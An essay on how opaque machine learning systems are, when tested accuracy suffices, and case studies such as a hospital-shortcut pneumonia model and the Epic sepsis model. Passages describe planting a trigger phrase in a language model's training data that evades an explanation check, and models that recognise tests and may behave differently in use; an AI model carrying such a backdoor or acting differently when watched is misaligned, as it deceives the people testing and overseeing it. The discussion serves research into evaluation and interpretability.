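# How much interpretability machine learning systems need, and whether they have it

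## What it means to call a machine learning system opaque

Machine learning is a way of making software without writing out the rules it follows. A developer chooses a general design and collects examples, and an automatic procedure called training adjusts the numbers inside the design until its outputs fit the examples. The resulting programs can read medical scans, score loan applicants and, in the case of large language models, converse and write code, but their makers cannot always fully explain them. A system is opaque when the people concerned cannot tell how or why it produces its outputs. It is interpretable when a given person can understand its workings well enough for a given purpose.

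People disagree about how much opacity matters. Some hold that good test results are enough evidence, or that the reasoning of a human judge or doctor is no easier to inspect. Others say that researchers can now understand the systems well enough. They all use the terms "black box", "transparent" and "interpretable", but often mean different things by them, so it helps to start with what happens inside such a system.

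### Written programs and trained numbers

IBM engineers wrote Deep Blue, the chess program that defeated Garry Kasparov. It contained many numbers and generated many more as it ran. Yudkowsky and Soares (2025) write in *Do experts understand what’s going on inside AIs?* that the engineers could have explained the entire meaning of each number and predicted with some confidence what changing it would do. Both writers campaign on the dangers of AI and have an interest in contrasting such programs with machine learning systems, but programmers ordinarily have a reason for each number they put into a program.

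Most of the systems that people call black boxes are deep neural networks, whose parts Fleisher (2022) describes in *Understanding, Idealization, and Explainable AI*. The smallest part is the neuron, which takes in several numbers, multiplies each by a weight, adds up the products and applies a fixed function to the sum to produce one number. Neuron *j* with inputs *x*ᵢ and weights *w*ᵢⱼ computes the sum net*ⱼ* = Σᵢ *w*ᵢⱼ*x*ᵢ, and in the simplest case it sends a signal onward only if that sum exceeds a threshold. With inputs of 1 and 0.5 and weights of 0.8 and −0.6, the sum is 0.5, so the neuron sends a signal if the threshold is 0.3 but not if it is 0.6.

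Neurons are arranged in layers. The input layer receives the raw data, for example the brightness of each pixel in a photograph, and the output layer gives the answer, for example "cat" or "not a cat". Hidden layers lie between them, and a network with at least two of these counts as deep. Training changes the weights whenever the network makes a mistake on its training data. Nobody could choose the weights one by one, because even a small network may have millions of them. Fleisher wrote in 2022 that some of the largest systems had hundreds of billions of connections, and some later models have more than a trillion.

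Anyone who has a neural network's file can print every weight, and anyone who runs the network can also print every activation, which is the output of a neuron for a given input. The weights stay the same across inputs while the activations change, and researchers who look inside networks mostly study the activations. Neither the weights nor the activations are labeled with what they represent. The developers know how a neuron works, how the neurons connect and which procedure set the weights, but they may still not know why the network gives its answers or why it is reliable at its task.

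People can know every step of a neural network's calculation without understanding how the network works. Yudkowsky and Soares compare this to a car's differential, the mechanism that lets two wheels on one axle turn at different speeds. An explanation in terms of quantum fields would be correct and in a sense complete, but someone who asks how a differential works wants to know about the gears. A neural network's arithmetic is like the physics in this example. The missing explanation, like the one about gears, would cover which parts of the network respond to which things in the world and what each part contributes to the answer. Fleisher adds that even a researcher who found out exactly what each part tracks might discover that it tracks some complicated pattern for which people have no word.

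Opacity has practical consequences. Suppose most cats in a set of training photographs are lying on sofas. A network could then score well by detecting sofas, and a reader could not tell this from its list of weights. A pattern like this, which predicts the right answer in the training and test data but not in real use, is called a shortcut.

Mechanistic interpretability researchers try to work out what the parts inside a network represent and do. A circuit is a set of connected parts said to produce one behaviour, such as closing a quotation mark that the text has opened. Single neurons are often hard to interpret because many respond to several unrelated things. According to the superposition hypothesis, this happens because a network stores more concepts than it has neurons by overlapping unrelated ones. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that researchers train to undo this overlap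 by splitting the first network's internal activity into many separate, more readable parts.

### Secrecy, expertise and scale

Secrecy, like size and missing labels, can keep people from seeing into a system. It is one of three sources of opacity that Jenna Burrell distinguished in 2016 and that Fleisher adopts. Fleisher's examples of systems that companies treat as trade secrets are Facebook's news feed, YouTube's recommendations and COMPAS, a program that advises American courts on sentencing. A secret model may be quite simple, in which case publishing it is enough to let anyone with the relevant training understand it.

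Many people lack technical training, which is a separate source of opacity. Even an algorithm much simpler than a neural network takes technical knowledge to follow, so a published model can remain opaque to most of the people it scores until somebody explains it in terms they know.

The scale of the computation makes a network opaque even to its own developers, who have full access and the relevant training. People usually mean this kind of opacity when they call a neural network a black box, and it is the hardest of the three to remove. If a court ordered a company to publish the weights of a large network, the secrecy would end, but the public would receive several hundred billion unlabelled numbers that even experts could not readily interpret.

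### The whole model and the single decision

Whether a system is opaque also depends on what someone wants to understand about it. A regulator who suspects that a lender's model discriminates needs to know how it treats applicants in general, while an applicant the model rejected wants to know about that one decision.

A readable model is simple enough for a person to follow directly, so someone who knows its rule can also explain its individual results. For example, if a lender's score adds two points for a steady job and subtracts one for each missed payment, anyone who knows the rule can work out an applicant's result by hand and say what would have changed it. The same is true of a small decision tree.

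People explain an opaque model by applying a separate method after training, and researchers often call the resulting explanations post hoc. Some of these methods are global, meaning that they build a simpler model that imitates the opaque one over its whole range of inputs. Others are local. LIME, a well-known example, fits a simple linear equation to the opaque model's behaviour around one case and uses the equation to pick out the features that mattered most to that decision. The result is a feature attribution, an explanation that gives each input a number for its share in one output.

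A feature attribution can be correct for one applicant but not apply to the next. The model may have refused the first over income and the second over an old debt. Even many correct local explanations may not explain the model as a whole, because the next case may resemble none of them. An explanation may also be wrong about its own case. Fleisher notes that the simpler model used for the explanation computes a very different algorithm from the opaque one and sometimes makes a different prediction. An explanation is faithful if it matches what the model actually computes, however plausible it sounds. The same test applies to chain of thought, the text that a language model produces on the way to its answer. Such text reads like an account of a single decision, but its fluency is not evidence that the account is faithful.

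### A claim that failed

In 2023 the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz submitted written evidence to the House of Lords Communications and Digital Committee's inquiry into large language models. The firm wrote that advocates of AI safety guidelines often bring up the "black box" nature of AI models, but that "recent advancements in the AI sector have resolved this issue", and that this ensured the integrity of open-source models. The same sentence appeared in a letter to President Biden, whose signatories included the programmer John Carmack, the economist Tyler Cowen and Yann LeCun, then the head of AI research at Meta.

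The firm also made the claim to the US Senate. Martin Casado, a general partner at Andreessen Horowitz, wrote in a statement for a Senate forum on 6 December 2023 that "recent advances by the AI industry have now solved this problem" (Casado, 2023, *Written Statement of Martin Casado*). Neither version of the sentence identified any of the advances.

The sentence was part of an argument against restricting open-source AI. Casado wrote that open software is safe because thousands or even millions of people pore over each line in search of flaws. That is a fair description of written code, but most of an open AI model is a file of weights, and no number of volunteers can find a flaw by reading weights line by line. Publishing the file removes secrecy but not the opacity of scale. The word "transparent" makes this difference easy to miss. Casado promised that open-source models would remain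 transparent, and in perhaps the most common sense Fleisher lists, a system is transparent when its code and development process are open to the public. A model can meet that standard and still be opaque to everyone who downloads it.

Researchers rejected the claim. Neel Nanda, who leads the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, said that almost anyone in machine learning should have known it was false, and that it was "not within the bounds of reasonable misinterpretation". Leo Gao, an OpenAI researcher known for work on sparse autoencoders, gave the field's usual view in 2024 when he said it was "quite accurate to say we don't understand how neural networks work". Carmack then conceded that the statement was "clearly incorrect", added "but I don't care much about that issue", and said he had not proofread what he signed. Casado, when pressed, also acknowledged that it was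 untrue. Yudkowsky and Soares, who collected these replies, knew of no attempt by the firm or any signatory to correct the record with either government.

The House of Lords committee does not seem to have needed the correction. Its report, *Large language models and generative AI* (February 2024), cited the firm's evidence on competition and on the danger of large companies capturing their regulators, but still described the way a model arrives at an answer as a "black box" because nobody can always trace how a particular input leads to a particular output. The report also gave the difficulty of interpreting models as one reason for doubting how soon they should be put to high-stakes uses such as critical national infrastructure.

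It is less clear where the firm got the idea. In *EIS XIII*, Casper (2024) partly blamed the AI company Anthropic for overselling its work on sparse autoencoders. Commenters replied that Anthropic's researchers had been open about how much work remained, and that the error was the investors' own. Casper called these points "basically fair" but still thought that broad phrases about "interpretable features for large models" encouraged the misconception. The timing supports the commenters on that phrase, at least, because it comes from a May 2024 paper. Anthropic's result from the previous autumn concerned a small language model with a single layer. If that was one of the "recent advancements", somebody had overgeneralised a finding about one very small network to AI models in general.

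### What a checkable claim has to name

The firm's sentence might have been true if it had made a narrower claim. Nanda could dismiss it because, on any natural reading, it covered every model and every question a person might have about one. The word "interpretable" does not narrow such a claim. Fleisher cites Zachary Lipton's 2018 paper on the meanings of interpretability, along with several other works, for the complaint that researchers do not agree on what the term means. Fleisher also reports that some see this disagreement as a reason to doubt that the concept is useful. People often treat interpretability as something they know when they see it.

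Fleisher proposes defining the whole family of terms through understanding, so that a system is interpretable if the relevant people can understand it. These are its developers, the organisations that use it and, most importantly, the people its decisions affect. This is an improvement because anyone who calls a system interpretable must say who can understand it. But understanding comes in degrees, and people can believe they understand a system when they do not. An interpretability claim that others can check must therefore specify four things: the person, the system, the task that the person understands the system well enough to do, and the test that shows this. The firm's sentence mentioned "AI models" but gave none of the other three. The same requirements apply to better-informed claims, including one from 2026 that networks are "already clean" inside.

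A 2024 demonstration illustrates a claim with all four parts. Many language models of the time generated the answer that 9.11 was greater than 9.9, and when asked for an explanation, they generated further arguments for the wrong answer. Researchers at Transluce, an independent laboratory, studied this error in Llama 3.1-8B-Instruct, a fairly small model. They had already recorded what kinds of text most strongly activated each neuron and trained another AI to summarise the records in English. They then gave the model the question and checked which neurons were most active, especially at the word "bigger". The summaries for some of the most active neurons mentioned the September 11 attacks, dates in general and Bible verses. As a date or a Bible verse, 9.11 does come after 9.9. When the researchers suppressed those neurons' activations, the model gave the right answer.

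Here the system is one named model, the people are the researchers who built the tool, and the task is to find and remove the cause of one error. The test is suppressing the activations, which provides most of the evidence. The English summaries alone might have been a coincidence or a plausible story, whereas a changed answer is evidence that the activations helped to cause the mistake. The claim is very narrow and does not extend to the model's other errors, to larger models or to a member of the public without the tool. Yudkowsky, who applauded the demonstration, remarked that the same repair would have been trivial in a five-line Python program.

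## When tested performance is enough without an explanation

Transluce's researchers explained one error in one small model. Most people who use or regulate a machine learning system cannot get even that limited an explanation, and some philosophers and doctors think they often don't need one. Some of them argue that good test results justify using a system whether or not anyone can explain it. Others argue that people cannot accurately explain their own decisions either, so it is inconsistent to demand this of machines.

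### The comparison with medicines

Doctors prescribed aspirin as a painkiller for nearly a century before anyone understood how it worked. They have used lithium to stabilise patients' moods for half a century and still do not know for certain why it helps. The philosopher Alex John London used both examples in 2019 to defend opaque medical AI. His argument, which Hatherley, Sparrow and Howard (2023), in *The Virtues of Interpretable Medical AI*, describe in order to criticise it, runs roughly like this:

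1. Patients need a medical system to give right answers.
2. Tests on cases with known answers can measure how often it does so, even if nobody understands how.
3. A hospital that picks a less accurate system because it is easier to understand will get more answers wrong, and wrong answers harm patients.
4. Knowledge of the causes of disease is so incomplete that a convincing explanation is weaker evidence than a good test.
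5. Hospitals should therefore use the most accurate system they have, opaque or not, unless a simpler one brings some benefit that makes up for the extra errors.

London called a blanket preference for simpler models "simply a lethal prejudice". The history of medicine gives good support to his fourth premise, because tests have corrected plausible but mistaken explanations. Surgeons long treated breast cancer with radical mastectomy because they reasoned that removing as much tissue as possible would keep the cancer from returning, until clinical trials showed they were wrong. Another large trial gave beta-carotene and vitamin A supplements to people at high risk of lung cancer, and researchers stopped it early because those taking the supplements developed more lung cancer than those who were not.

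Nigam Shah, a professor of medicine at Stanford, also compares AI models to drugs in Stanford HAI's *Should AI Models Be Explainable?* (2021). He says doctors do not fully know how most of the 4,900 routinely prescribed drugs work, and that for AI models too, "judicious testing should be enough". He describes a model that predicts which hospital patients will soon die. One of its strongest signals was a visit from a priest. A doctor who learned this might stop trusting the model, since the visit does not cause the death. But if the patient is beyond treatment, the doctor should call the family, and to decide that, the doctor only needs to know how often such predictions have come true.

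Shah's example works because the priest's visit does not depend on what is wrong with the patient. A doctor who hoped to save the patient would need to know the cause. Shah does not extend the argument to every decision. He wants the law to require causal explanations when automated systems deny people job interviews, bail, loans or housing.

Durán and Jongsma (2021) reach a similar conclusion from the theory of knowledge. Reliabilists hold that a belief is justified if it comes from a process that usually produces true beliefs. People can know that there is a table in front of them without knowing how eyesight works. Durán and Jongsma argue that a doctor can likewise be justified in trusting a chemotherapy dose that a reliable AI system recommends. They write that their answer to opacity "makes no attempts to solve it".

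The standard of reliability that Buijsman (2026) describes in *Accuracy is not all you need! The Reasons to Require AI Explainability* requires more than a high test score. It also covers how people specified, coded and maintained the system, and whether experts regard its inputs as a sound basis for the decision. A program that rated people's criminality from photographs of their faces would fail this standard even with an excellent score, because experts know that the shape of a face is no guide to crime. This is a sensible safeguard, but it only works when people can spot the problem without knowing how the system reaches its decisions. A radiologist would approve of chest scans as a basis for diagnosing pneumonia, but would still not know which part of the scan an opaque model was using.

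Krishnan (2020), whom Buijsman also discusses, argues that a regulator can find discrimination even in a system nobody can read by comparing outcomes across groups, and can often correct it without an explanation of the model. This seems right for groups that somebody has thought to compare.

Drug trials, however, are more demanding than typical tests of medical AI. In a randomised trial, researchers assign patients by chance to a drug or an alternative and record what happens to them. In a typical test of a medical AI system, developers compare its outputs with the correct labels on stored cases, which is closer to showing that a drug has the intended effect in a test tube. A drug's composition also stays the same, while some machine learning tools keep changing in response to new data after approval, as *Explainability, Public Reason, and Medical Artificial Intelligence* points out. The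 article still defends the use of unexplainable medical AI, at least where the risk is lower, provided that it undergoes rigorous performance testing and review by public bodies.

### What a clean test record proves

Suppose a hospital tests a system on 3,000 independent cases and it makes no mistakes. A system with a true failure rate of *p* would get all 3,000 right with probability (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰, which is about 5% when *p* is 0.1% and smaller when *p* is higher. The hospital can therefore conclude with 95% confidence that the system's failure rate is below about 0.1%.

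The rule of three generalizes this result. If *n* independent tests produce no failures, the failure rate is below about 3/*n* with 95% confidence. The 3 comes from solving (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives *p* ≈ ln(20)/*n*, where ln(20) ≈ 2.996. The rule applies only when there are no failures. A single failure in the 3,000 tests would raise the limit to about 0.16%.

This is strong evidence, and the hospital did not need to look inside the system to get it. But now suppose that 2% of the hospital's real patients are of a kind that never appeared in the tests, for example people with a new type of implant that shows up on scans. The overall failure rate is then

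overall rate = 0.98 × (rate on familiar cases) + 0.02 × (rate on unfamiliar cases).

The tests limit only the first of these rates. Out of 100,000 patients, 98,000 are familiar, and at a rate of 0.1% the system would fail on 98 of them. It could fail on any number of the other 2,000, so the overall rate could be as high as 2.1%, about 21 times what the hospital thought it had shown. More tests of the same kind would hardly help. With 300,000 clean tests, the limit for the familiar patients would fall from 98 failures to about one, but the system could still fail on all of the other 2,000.

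The calculation went wrong because the rule of three assumes that the tests are a random sample of the cases the system will handle. If the hospital had chosen them at random, the chance that 3,000 tests would include nobody from the 2% would have been 0.98³⁰⁰⁰, far less than one in a trillion. The hospital must have collected its test cases in some other way, perhaps from old records or from another hospital.

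A random sample solves this problem for the average but not for every patient. A sample of 3,000 will more often than not include nobody with a condition that affects one patient in 5,000. The system could fail on every patient with that condition and the overall limit of 0.1% would still hold, because these failures would add only 0.02 percentage points to the overall failure rate.

The tests must also be independent. If the 3,000 scans came from 100 patients with 30 scans each, and the system tended to be right on all of a patient's scans or wrong on all of them, the hospital would have only about 100 independent tests, and the rule would give a limit of 3%.

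### Two models with the same test results

An explanation might reveal what the system would do with the unfamiliar 2%. In *Prediction certification cannot replace explanation certification*, Shakhovska, Izonin and Mitoulis (2026) argue that some failures on unfamiliar cases show up only in evidence about how a model decides. They first prove a theorem by constructing two models.

Suppose one model computes a score *s*(*x*) from its inputs, and a second computes *s*(*x*) + *Wv*, where *v* is one additional input and *W* is a large weight. In all the test data *v* is zero, perhaps because it stands for a phrase that no test message contains, or a sensor that only gives a signal in an emergency. The two models then give identical outputs on every test, so they have the same accuracy and the same result on any other measure calculated from those outputs. When *v* becomes 1 in real use, the second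 model's score rises by *W* and its answer can change. In a numerical check with artificial data and *W* = 8, the two models were identical in testing, but in use the first was right 82% of the time and the second 41%.

So nobody can use test results to tell the models apart, except by luck. Shakhovska and her co-authors conclude that an inspector needs access to the model's structure, and that companies that sell access to a model without revealing its weights would have to arrange this in a secure setting. But the theorem covers only data like the data in the original tests, so it does not quite require access to the structure. An inspector who could choose the inputs could set *v* to 1 and see the answer change. That would be easy with a dozen inputs, but hopeless if *v* stood for one phrase among all the phrases people might write.

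Their experiments show how this could happen. They collected 30,066 messages from eleven Telegram channels that report on war, and trained a simple linear model to predict which messages people would forward most. Then, acting as an attacker, they planted a rare textual cue in up to 80% of the training messages from the heavily forwarded group. When they added the cue to messages afterwards, the model labelled 88% of them as heavily forwarded, compared with 28% without the planting. The model's accuracy on matching validation data rose from 73% to 89%, because the cue made the task easier. Its coverage, the share of cases in which the model's set of likely answers contains the right one, stayed at the intended 90%, so anyone watching both figures would have thought the model was improving.

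The researchers also measured how far the model's feature attributions had moved from those of a trusted reference model, where zero means no change. This distance rose from 0.10 to 0.18 as the attack grew stronger, and its correlation with the attack's success was 0.79. But elsewhere in the study they withhold approval only when the distance passes 0.20, so the poisoned model would have passed the explanation check as well. The measure also needs a reference model that somebody already trusts. The researchers call it fidelity, but attributions can resemble the reference without being faithful to how the model works.

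The check did worse on a language model. Shakhovska and colleagues adapted the small model Qwen2.5-1.5B to the same task and planted a trigger phrase in its training data. With the phrase in 20% of one group's messages, the attack succeeded 99% of the time, compared with 39% before, and coverage stayed between 88% and 90%. The explanation check also missed the trigger, because the researchers ran it on messages that did not contain the phrase. They report this as a limit of their method. They did only one training run at each level of poisoning.

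Under ordinary conditions, checking coverage and checking attributions picked up different problems. As the news changed, the linear model's coverage fell from 93% in January to 82% in May, while its attributions hardly moved. When the researchers cut the training set from 4,000 messages to 300, the attributions moved from 0.13 to 0.33 while coverage was still 91%. They found the same pattern in 36,642 Reddit posts about climate. They also combined the signals into a warning score that can be computed without knowing the correct answers. When the Telegram model answered only the 70% of messages with the lowest warning scores, its error rate fell from 29% to 23%.

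The theorem generalizes the hospital example, with *v* marking the patients missing from the tests. It proves that test results cannot rule out a dependence that the tests never trigger. It leaves open whether existing explanation methods can find such a dependence, and in the language model they did not.

### Accurate tools and the people who use them

Even a system that is accurate on every kind of case may not improve decisions, because a person usually decides how to use its output. Hatherley and colleagues argue that London too quickly assumes accurate tools will make patients healthier. Doctors may ignore a tool they cannot understand, and people are more likely to reject an algorithm's advice when it seems opaque, even after seeing it perform well. A somewhat less accurate system that doctors use could then do more good than a more accurate one they ignore. Hatherley and colleagues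 add that simpler models may be no less accurate, which would undermine London's third premise.

Buijsman collects experiments in which accurate tools failed to help. In one from 2023, participants judged whether hotel reviews were deceptive. They were right 55.5% of the time on their own and 53.9% with help from a system that was right 86% of the time. When the system disagreed with them, they kept their own answer in 72% of cases. Telling people how accurate a system is does not help much either. In a 2019 study, people agreed with a model 81% of the time when told it was 95% accurate, and 75% of the time when told it was 60% accurate.

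People can also trust a system too much. In a 2022 study, 181 professional recruiters assessed 44 job candidates with help from AI. Recruiters using a system that was 85% accurate did worse overall than those using one that was 75% accurate, apparently because they made less effort. The group with the more accurate system spent less time on the task and clicked on fewer things.

These results weaken the argument from accuracy, but they do not show that explanations are the remedy. Buijsman acknowledges that in several studies feature attributions made little or no difference to how well people used a system. He attributes this to the poor quality of current explanations, which may be right but is hard to confirm until better ones exist. He also concedes that if people do get better results with an opaque system, those results give no reason to reject it. The experiments therefore support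 testing the person and the tool together, as a drug trial would, which London could accept without giving up his main point.

Buijsman also objects that a person who thinks a decision about them is wrong needs to know the reasoning in order to dispute it. This objection is harder to answer with a better test, because an accuracy figure does not provide that reasoning. Even so, the tool may not need an explanation. Robbins argued in 2019 that the requirement for an explanation should apply to decisions, not to the tools behind them. Buijsman describes several arrangements that allow a decision to be explained without explaining the tool.

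One health insurer uses an AI system to score incoming claims. The company pays the high-scoring ones automatically and passes the rest to employees, who assess them without help from the AI. Everyone whose claim the company refuses can therefore get reasons from the person who made the decision. The company only needs the opaque system to be reliable about which claims to pay, and it can check that by sampling. If a group's honest claims always scored low, its members would still wait longer for their money, but the company could discover this from its records.

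Researchers have tried similar arrangements in hospitals. One system for sepsis, a dangerous reaction to infection, suggests possible diagnoses and further tests. The doctor makes the diagnosis and can justify it from the test results. In a Swedish study of breast cancer screening, one radiologist and one AI system read each scan separately, and either could send the woman for further examination. Together they found more cancers than the usual two radiologists, and the screening took less work. In each case, someone can explain the final decision without explaining the AI.

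### Whether people are any more transparent

The second main defence of opaque systems compares them with people. Hill, in *Against the Double Standard Argument in AI Ethics*, puts it in three steps:

1. Opaque AI systems are at least as transparent as human decision-makers.
2. If they are, it is a mistake to demand that they become more transparent.
3. The demand is therefore a mistake.

Hill is criticising Zerilli, Knott and colleagues (2018), in *Transparency in Algorithmic and Human Decision-Making*, whose position is milder than this. They support a right to an explanation of automated decisions and object only to the kind that some regulators seem to want, which would describe the system's internal workings. A judge usually gives a few reasons for a decision, and people can accept or challenge it on that basis without a description of her brain.

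The reasons a loan officer gives may not accurately describe how she decided. Zerilli and colleagues point out that people are often wrong about their own motives and good at inventing reasons afterwards. They quote a researcher who says that human credit checkers rely heavily on the first few seconds and on how much they like an applicant, so a well-dressed person has a better chance of a loan than an unshaven one. This is one researcher's opinion, but few people would expect a loan officer to record such influences in the file.

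Evidence also suggests that people hold algorithms to a stricter standard than humans without noticing. In three experiments by Andrea Bonezzi of New York University and colleagues, described by Young (2022), participants demanded more transparency from algorithms than from human decision-makers. The researchers suggest that people object more to opaque algorithms because they wrongly believe they understand how other people decide.

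Zerilli and his co-authors want machines to be explained in terms of what the philosopher Daniel Dennett called the intentional stance. People take this stance when they predict what something will do by treating it as a rational agent with beliefs and goals, such as a chess computer that "wants" to protect its queen. The alternative is the design stance, in which people predict behaviour from how the thing is built. In a later paper, Zerilli claims only that intentional-stance explanations will often be sufficient, and considers when people need deeper ones.

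In *Algorithmic and human decision making*, Günther and Kasirzadeh (2021) use the crash of Lion Air Flight 610, which killed 189 people in October 2018, as an example of a case where people needed a deeper explanation. The aircraft, a Boeing 737 Max, had an automatic system for correcting its angle. From the intentional stance, the system "believed" that the nose was too high and "decided" to push it down. This description is accurate but useless to anyone trying to prevent another crash. They needed to know that the system relied heavily on a single sensor, and that the sensor had failed.

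Günther and Kasirzadeh think it is justified to ask more of machines than of people, because engineers can examine and change a machine's design, while nobody can do the same with a human brain. People also choose the design, so they are responsible for it. Günther and Kasirzadeh add that people have a right to privacy that machines lack. Their argument is convincing for the 737 Max, whose software followed rules that engineers had written, but it does not show that a comparable explanation is available for a neural network.

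Their other argument deals with networks directly. A network that recognises dogs may rely on a quantity such as *x*₁⁷ · (1/*x*₂³) · *x*₄ · ∛*x*₅, where each *x* is the colour of one pixel. No ordinary belief corresponds to this quantity, so nobody can say what the network "believes" about dogs or give the kind of explanation that Zerilli and colleagues recommend. Günther and Kasirzadeh say that people must then explain the network by its design instead. But the known design of a large network would not explain why the network mistook a particular wolf for a dog.

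Hill accepts the first premise for the sake of argument and attacks the second. He says human minds are opaque, but their opacity is stable, much the same from person to person, and fairly safe. AI systems differ from one another, change quickly and can go wrong in ways that no human would. His most extreme example is the thought experiment in which an AI system turns the universe into paper clips because this satisfies its instructions. He also gives the more ordinary example of prejudice, which takes familiar forms in humans, while an opaque system may develop new forms that people do not know to look for.

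The best reply to the double-standard argument seems to be that a short test is enough for a person because we have long experience with other people. A driving test takes less than an hour and covers only a few situations, but the examiner already knows a great deal about how people see and react, and can assume that someone who stops at red lights will not mistake the moon for one. Tesla's driving software did mistake a full moon for an orange traffic light and slowed down on the highway. We have no equivalent experience with a new machine learning system, so its makers have to supply the missing evidence by testing it much more widely or by finding out how it works.

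The comparison with people also leaves out what happens after someone gives a reason. Buijsman notes that other people can judge a stated reason even if it doesn't perfectly describe the speaker's thinking. An appeal court can overturn a judge's ruling if her stated reasons are legally wrong, whatever her real motives were. Lawyers are also likely to hold her to the same reasons in the next case. A machine-generated reason is useful in this way only if it helps predict what the system will do next time.

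### When the reliability argument holds

London's argument is sound for some systems. Four conditions determine which ones, and people can check most of them without examining the model's internals.

The tests have to resemble use. The simplest way to ensure this is to draw test cases at random from those the system will handle, in the place where it will handle them, and to repeat this as the cases change. The Telegram model, for example, lost eleven percentage points of coverage in four months. It also helps to ask the developer which kinds of case the tests left out and how common they are, to estimate how much of the failure rate is still unknown.

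Someone also has to measure the outcomes that matter, with the system's actual users involved. This is easier for some decisions than for others. A hospital can follow the patients it treats. A lender learns whether the people it accepted repay their loans, but not whether the people it refused would have. Bail decisions have the same problem, because a defendant kept in jail can't show that he would have come back for trial. A high accuracy figure for such a system depends partly on guesses about the people it turned down, which is a good reason to agree with Shah that they should get an explanation.

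Tested performance is enough without an explanation only if errors are reversible or at least do little harm. The first few unfamiliar cases then serve as extra tests. An insurer that pays a bad claim, for example, loses some money, notices the mistake in a routine check and adjusts the threshold. But if a single error could bring down an aircraft, the testing has to be finished before anyone flies. Showing with 95% confidence that such a failure happens less than once in a million uses takes about three million independent tests without a failure, by the rule of three, and the result applies only to the kinds of case tested.

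Finally, the system must behave the same way in tests as in use. Drugs meet this condition, and so does an ordinary image classifier given the same image. Some advanced language models, however, can recognise when someone is testing them. If a model acts on this, the input *v* from the theorem is whether the model is in real use, which is zero in every test and one afterwards. The tests then contain no cases of the kind the model meets in use, so no number of clean results puts a limit on how often it will fail there.

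## Failures that good test results did not reveal

Hospitals, researchers and AI companies have several times relied on a good test result and later discovered a serious fault in the system. In most of these cases nobody discovered the fault by explaining the model, although people often cite them as proof that machine learning systems must be explainable. A better test would have revealed some of the faults, and others arose because the developers gave the system the wrong goal. In a few cases the model's opacity did hide the fault.

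### Faults that a better test would have shown

Medical studies often score a model by its area under the curve, or AUC. This is the chance that the model gives a randomly chosen sick patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one, with ties counting as half. A perfect model has an AUC of 1, and random guessing gives 0.5.

A model can reach a respectable AUC without detecting any disease. Suppose two hospitals have 1,000 patients each. At the first, 300 have pneumonia, and at the second only 10 do. A model ignores everything except the hospital, and gives all patients at the first a high score and all patients at the second a low one. With 310 sick patients and 1,690 healthy ones, there are 310 × 1,690 = 523,900 ways to pair a sick patient with a healthy one:

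- In 300 × 990 = 297,000 pairs, the sick patient is at the first hospital and the healthy one at the second, so the model ranks them correctly.
- In 10 × 700 = 7,000 pairs it is the other way round, and the model ranks them wrongly.
- In the remaining 219,900 pairs both patients are at the same hospital, so they tie.

The AUC is (297,000 + ½ × 219,900) / 523,900, or about 0.78. Within either hospital, every pair is a tie, so the AUC is 0.5.

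The same effect can make a mediocre model look good. If the model had an AUC of 0.75 within each hospital but still ranked every patient at the first hospital above every patient at the second, its AUC on the pooled patients would be (297,000 + 0.75 × 219,900) / 523,900, or about 0.88.

In *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) trained neural networks to screen chest X-rays. One network learned from images taken at Mount Sinai Hospital in New York, where 34.2% of the images had a pneumonia label, and at the National Institutes of Health (NIH), where 1.2% did. On new images from both places combined, its AUC was 0.931, but it was 0.805 on Mount Sinai's images alone and 0.733 on the NIH's alone. Sorting the patients by hospital, without using the X-rays, gave an AUC of 0.861 on the combined images.

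The network's AUC was 0.815 on images from a third hospital system, in Indiana. That is no worse than its AUC within either of its original hospitals, so it is not evidence that the network works worse in a new place. Splitting the test results by hospital was enough to show that the 0.931 was misleading. The Indiana figure is rather uncertain, because only 39 of those images showed pneumonia.

To test whether networks would exploit a difference between hospitals, the researchers built training sets with the same overall rate of pneumonia but varied the gap between the hospitals' rates. When the rate was 5% at both Mount Sinai and the NIH, the AUC was 0.739 on pooled images from the two hospitals and 0.732 on images from Indiana. When the rate was 9.9% at Mount Sinai and 0.1% at the NIH, the AUC rose to 0.899 on the pooled images and fell to 0.641 on those from Indiana.

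Explanations played a small part in this discovery. The researchers trained a separate network to identify the hospital, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of images from Mount Sinai and the NIH. They then drew heatmaps of the regions that indicated the hospital. These highlighted a metal token that technicians place in the corner of the image to mark left or right, though most other regions indicated the hospital too. The maps showed that a shortcut was available, but they described the hospital-identifying network, not the one that detected pneumonia.

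Another network could tell with 100% accuracy whether a Mount Sinai image came from the wards or the emergency department. Zech and colleagues learned why only when they looked through the images. The two departments used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were in inverted colours.

Testing at another hospital does not catch a shortcut that works everywhere. Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest tube, for example, so a model could score well at any hospital by detecting tubes, but it would miss patients who had not yet been treated. The Epic Sepsis Model had a similar fault.

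Epic Systems, which sells medical records software, released a model in 2018 to give early warning of sepsis, and hundreds of American hospitals adopted it. Epic reported AUCs of 0.76 to 0.83. Karandeep Singh and colleagues then checked the model on nearly 40,000 hospital stays in Michigan, leaving out scores that came after a clinician had intervened. The University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed* gives their result as an AUC of 0.63. The model raised an alert for nearly one patient in five, and only 12% of those patients had sepsis. It missed two-thirds of the 2,552 sepsis cases and flagged only 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time.

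Hospitals had used the model routinely without noticing this. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, points out that clinicians see alerts one patient at a time, so they cannot judge how well a system performs across a population. Clinicians may still have learned to ignore the model's alerts. At one large health system, staff acknowledged only 13% of them in 2023, according to *When the algorithm passes the test but fails the patient*.

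A second Michigan study found out where the good scores had come from. The researchers took the model's scores for 77,000 adult patients and calculated the AUC at different stages of the hospital stay. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection* (2024) gives the results:

| Scores included | AUC |
|---|---|
| All scores during the stay | 0.87 |
| Only those before the patient met the criteria for sepsis | 0.62 |
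| Only those before anyone ordered a blood culture | 0.53 |

The Epic sepsis model was little better than guessing until a doctor already suspected an infection and ordered blood cultures, which is too late for an early warning. Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues found in *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (2024) that it caught 14.7% of sepsis cases in two Texas emergency departments, with a median warning time of zero minutes.

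Even a simple explanation would probably have helped here. The first version of the model was a penalized logistic regression, which is essentially a weighted sum of facts about the patient, and its inputs included antibiotics. It was opaque to hospitals mainly because Epic kept it secret. A doctor who saw the list of inputs might well have asked how the model could give early warning if it depended on somebody having already prescribed antibiotics. Doctors' decisions had also distorted a well-known pneumonia model, which rated patients with asthma as low risk because they received more intensive care.

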